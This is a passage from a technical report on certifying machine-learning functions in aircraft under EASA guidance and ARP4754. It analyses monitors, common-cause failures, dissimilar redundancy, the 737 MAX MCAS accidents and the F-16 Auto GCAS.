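Each item must still have the assurance level required for any harm it could cause by itself. The items must also be independent in two ways. Their functions should have different requirements, as wheel brakes and reverse thrust do, so that one mistaken requirement cannot make both fail. They should also be developed differently, for example with different teams, code or processors, so that they do not contain the same programming error.

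Suppose a safety assessment classes a collision during automatic taxiing as hazardous. A learned function steers the aircraft, and an independent monitor with its own laser sensor can brake in time. Under ARP4754, the developer could build the monitor and brakes to level B and the learned function to level D, or all three to level C.

A table-based safety net does not benefit from this rule. In any given state, either the error table or the network supplies the advisory, and no other item checks it. A corrupted entry in the error table or a network error that the sweep missed can therefore send the pilot a wrong advisory. Either error can cause the hazardous failure alone, so both the table and the network need level B. The sweep is evidence that the network and error table are correct, but it does not protect the aircraft if either is wrong.

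### EASA's limits on learned items

In Issue 02, EASA bans both items at IDAL A or B and any "assurance level reduction" for items within AI/ML constituents. The same wording appears in the safety assessment section and in the chapter that adjusts the objectives to each application. EASA says it set these limits because it has little operational experience with its guidance and because some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels have no means of compliance yet. It intends to revisit the limits as experience grows.

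EASA sets tighter limits for air traffic management than for aircraft. It excludes software assurance levels 1 and 2 for air traffic management, and its table of objectives lists level 2 alongside level C for aircraft. A learned function could therefore be acceptable in a cockpit even if one of equivalent criticality was not acceptable in a control centre. EASA does not explain the difference.

The ban on reductions is less clear for a learned function behind a safety net with a high assurance level. If a taxiing collision were catastrophic, ARP4754 would permit a level A safety net with a level C learned function. On a strict reading, Issue 02 forbids this, because the network is an item inside an AI/ML constituent and its level would be reduced from A to C. On a looser reading, EASA forbids only trades inside the constituent, such as replacing one level C network with two at level D.

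The section on safety assessment gives the looser reading some support. EASA tells applicants to define a preliminary architecture and then allocate levels "down to the AI/ML constituent level", using ARP4754B with adaptation. It also lets constituents of one system have different levels. But the looser reading would make the ban on levels A and B easy to avoid, since a developer could add an external backup and call the network level C. It would also rely on level C evidence for learned items, and EASA has little experience with such evidence. A developer should therefore plan for the strict reading unless EASA agrees otherwise early in the project, because changing the architecture later would be expensive.

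Even on the looser reading, a developer could use the same safety net twice, first to justify level C for the network and then, under SRM-02, to excuse a gap in the level C evidence. The lower level is reasonable only if the developer has done the work for level C. A reviewer should therefore ask for a separate argument that the safety net is strong enough for both purposes.

If collision avoidance stays at level B, DLR's design is outside the limits on either reading. DLR could reply that EASA's reasons do not apply, because a full sweep is a means of compliance that works at any level. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA reasons similarly that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. That principle covers tools, not airborne functions, so DLR could cite it only as an analogy.

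Proposed Issue 03 may offer another route. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA proposes to lower the required level by one step for an AI application shown to have a "net safety benefit", meaning that it makes operations safer overall. A dedicated EASA board would judge the claim. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, and it could not take the level below a set floor. For collision avoidance, the reduction would lower the required level from B to C, just within the present limit. But this second-hand account does not establish whether EASA would let an applicant combine the reduction with the limits in Issue 02.

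The benefit would also be hard to show for DLR's networks, because an aircraft that could carry the reference table would be just as safe using the table. Any claim of a benefit would have to be about aircraft that would otherwise fly without the system because their computers lack the memory for the table.

EASA's public summaries of NPA 2025-07 do not specify assurance levels for learned items. EASA told Halldale only that assurance requirements would vary with the level of safety impact, as they do for conventional systems. Limits for particular kinds of equipment may come later, since *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes a move towards requirements for each domain. Some of the missing means of compliance could come from the joint EUROCAE and SAE standard for learned functions, now numbered ED-324/ARP6983. *AI-based Tooling* (ELISA, 2026), a set of workshop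 slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, gives the standard's planned publication date as the end of 2026.

### The effect of common causes

The rules on assurance levels depend on independence, and a short formula shows how much. Let *p* be the rate at which the learned function fails dangerously, *m* the share of those failures that the monitor misses by itself, and *b* the share whose cause also disables or misleads the monitor. The rate of undetected failures is then:

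undetected failures per hour = *p* × [*b* + (1 − *b*) × *m*]

Suppose the function fails once in 1,000 hours, the monitor misses one failure in 1,000, and 1% of failures have a common cause. The result is 0.001 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001), or about 1.1 in 100,000 per hour. Without common causes it would be one in a million. Varying *b* and *m* shows which matters more:

| Share with a common cause (*b*) | Monitor's own miss rate (*m*) | Undetected failures | Due to common causes |
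|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 hours | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 hours | 50% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1 in 91,000 hours | 91% |
| 1% | 0 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 100% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1 in 9,900 hours | 99% |

With *b* at 1%, even a monitor that missed failures only through common causes would only just meet the usual limit for a major failure condition. To meet the limit for a hazardous one, the monitor could fail together with the function in at most one in 10,000 of the function's failures. To show this by observation at 95% confidence, the developer would need about 30,000 failures of the function, none with a common cause. At one failure per 1,000 hours, this would take 30 million hours.

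Engineers can instead inject failures in a simulator, but only from causes they have thought of. They therefore also use common mode analysis, a systematic search for anything two items share, such as a power supply, a sensor, a database or a mistaken assumption. EASA notes that conventional safety assessments already treat development errors as a possible common source of failure.

The combined failure rate falls in proportion to the learned function's own failure rate. If the function fails once in 100,000 hours, the same 1% and 0.1% give 1.1 failures in 10 million hours, close to the ceiling for a hazardous failure. A highly critical function therefore still has to be reliable even with a safety net, unless the net's developer can show that common causes are extremely rare.

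The formula leaves out the backup. If the backup fails one time in 100 when needed, the first example has an additional 1 in 100,000 chance per hour of a failure that the monitor detects but the system cannot correct. The monitor's hardware can also break without anyone noticing. If it breaks once in 100,000 hours on average and technicians test it every 1,000 hours, it is out of order about 0.5% of the time, five times the miss rate assumed above. Testing it at every power-up makes this added risk negligible.

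Estimating *p* is harder than it looks from the formula. Suppose a vision network is wrong on one image in 10,000 and processes 30 images per second. If the errors were independent, there would be about 11 per hour. But consecutive images are nearly identical, so the errors might all come in one dangerous ten-second burst every 28 hours. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a thesis written with Leonardo's helicopter division, proposes measuring the "exceedance rate", the share of outputs above a set threshold. It leaves converting that rate into a probability of failure per flight hour to future work.

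### How independent separate versions are

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to get very reliable software by having several teams write separate versions from the same specification. If each version failed once in 1,000 cases and the failures were independent, any two would fail together once in a million cases. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

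Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the others were right on more than 99% of the inputs. But 1,255 inputs caused at least two versions to fail, about ten times as many as expected if the versions failed independently.

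The published counts also give a rough value for *b*. On average, a version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a pair failed together on about 13. So when one version failed, another had about a 1.8% chance of failing on the same input. By this measure, the 1% in the example above is a little optimistic for two programs that do the same job. Professional developers might do better than students, although carelessness is not the only cause of shared failures.

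Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 that separate teams tend to go wrong on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two teams work without communicating, 1% of inputs are hard, and each team's version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and never on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000, and both fail together on one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

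Neural networks seem especially prone to sharing errors, because developers often train them on similar data. *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Szegedy and colleagues, 2013) showed that small changes to images could cause a network to misclassify them. Networks with a different design, or trained on a separate part of the data, also misclassified many of the altered images. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) found that the errors of image classifiers became less correlated as their training methods differed more. Developers can therefore reduce shared errors by varying the training method, but two networks of different sizes trained in the same way may still make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that larger and more accurate language models had highly correlated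 errors even when they came from different companies.

Konstantin Dmitriev and colleagues (2023) used this kind of redundancy in *Runway Sign Classifier*. Their system finds and reads airport signs in camera images. An earlier version used one network and aimed for level D. To reach level C, they used two redundant and dissimilar networks, an established architectural technique that corresponds to the "D and D" entry for a major failure condition. They also added methods for managing the training data.

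Issue 02, which EASA published the following year, rules out this trade within an AI/ML constituent. Each network would need level C, and adding the second would improve safety without lowering the level required of the first. EASA also asks applicants who duplicate a function to check that the improvement is real, for example by showing that the two items have uncorrelated errors.

A developer can check whether two networks fail independently by counting the test signs that both misread. Suppose each network misreads 200 of 10,000 signs. If their errors are independent, both should misread about four of the same signs. If both misread 60, then 30% of each network's errors are shared with the other. If those 60 signs are mostly wet or partly covered, the developer also knows where the redundancy is weakest. But with only four joint errors expected, the test cannot support a claim that such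 errors are as rare as one in a million.

All this evidence concerns versions that do the same job from the same input. A monitor that measures the distance to an obstacle with a laser does a different job, so images that cause errors in the camera network might not affect it. It may still share a power supply with the network, or lose range in the same fog that obscures the camera's view.

### When the safety net causes the danger

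A safety net that can take control of an aircraft can do so at the wrong time. The best-known case of a harmful automatic override is MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, although MCAS contained no machine learning and was not a safety net for another function. Boeing added it so that the aircraft's handling would meet certification requirements at high angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). When the measured angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

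MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, also followed a false sensor reading. The two accidents killed 346 people.

Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract it. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other alerts that a failed sensor could set off at the same time. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and does not activate if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once per event, and pilots can always overcome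 its command with the control column.

The F-16's Auto GCAS shows how designers can limit needless interventions. It prevents crashes into the ground, often after the pilot has lost consciousness or become disoriented. Its designers put doing no harm first, then not impeding the pilot, then avoiding collisions. The system continuously predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored terrain map. It takes over only at the last moment, then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g. The US Air Force introduced the system in 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

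Acting so late requires a powerful recovery manoeuvre. The height lost while pulling out of a dive is proportional to 1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the load in g. Designers of large aeroplanes normally allow for 2.5 g in manoeuvres, so a pull-up at that limit loses about 2.7 times as much height as one at 5 g from the same speed and angle. A passenger aircraft would therefore need an earlier trigger, which would also interrupt more safe approaches.

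The cost of needless interventions can be added to the failure formula:

total danger per hour = *p* × [*b* + (1 − *b*) × *m*] + *f* × *h*

Here *f* is the number of needless interventions per hour and *h* is the chance that each one leads to the dangerous outcome. If there is one needless intervention every 100 hours and *h* is 1 in 1,000, the added term is 1 in 100,000 per hour, which nearly doubles the total in the first example.

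A stricter monitor misses fewer failures but usually makes more needless interventions. In the same example, reducing *m* from 0.1% to 0.01% lowers the rate of undetected failures by only 8%, because most of them come from causes that the monitor and function share. If the stricter threshold doubled the needless interventions, the total danger would rise by more than 40%. The designer would do better to look for the shared causes.

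The harm an intervention can do depends on the backup. A taxiing aircraft that brakes without reason usually causes a delay, but it might stop on an active runway. If a landing system withdraws its guidance in good visibility, the pilot still has the view through the windscreen. A false climb command close to other traffic could cause the collision that the system is meant to prevent.

### What conventional verification can establish

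Supporters of run-time monitors can reply that engineers can verify a simple safety net by conventional methods. Engineers can realistically meet all 71 objectives for level A for a program as short as the taxiing monitor. They can use the same methods to show that a redesigned override checks two sensors and acts only once.

Conventional verification works well for catching programming errors in the monitor, but it does not establish that the monitor's requirements are right. In the 737 MAX accidents, the fault was in the specification of MCAS, which let one sensor trigger repeated commands, and in the assumptions about the pilots. Investigators did not find that MCAS had departed from that specification. Conventional verification also reveals little about *b*, because testing the monitor alone cannot show which failures it shares with the learned function.

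The answer applies only to conventional monitors. A monitor that examines the values inside a network, or uses a second network to recognise unusual images, is also a machine-learning item. EASA's limits would then apply to the safety net too, so the developer could not build it to level A or B.

The case for using a conventional safety net with a highly critical function is strongest when the monitor and backup can keep the aircraft safe whatever the learned function does. The learned function then adds efficiency, comfort or range, and the safety argument hardly depends on its failure rate. Taxiing comes close to meeting this condition at speeds where the aircraft can stop within the laser's range. Landing in fog comes close only if the aircraft has another source of guidance good enough for the same visibility.

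For collision avoidance, a developer could try a small conventional table as the monitor. The table would be built to level B and would list, for each coarse region of the encounter, the advisories that are never acceptable there. If the network advised a left turn where the table ruled one out, the system would issue the table's own choice instead. The developer would have to show that the coarse table prevents collisions in closed-loop tests and rarely overrides good advice. The network and the table would also need separate position data. If both relied on the same ADS-B message and that message placed the other aircraft on the wrong side, the network could advise a turn towards the real traffic and the table would accept it.
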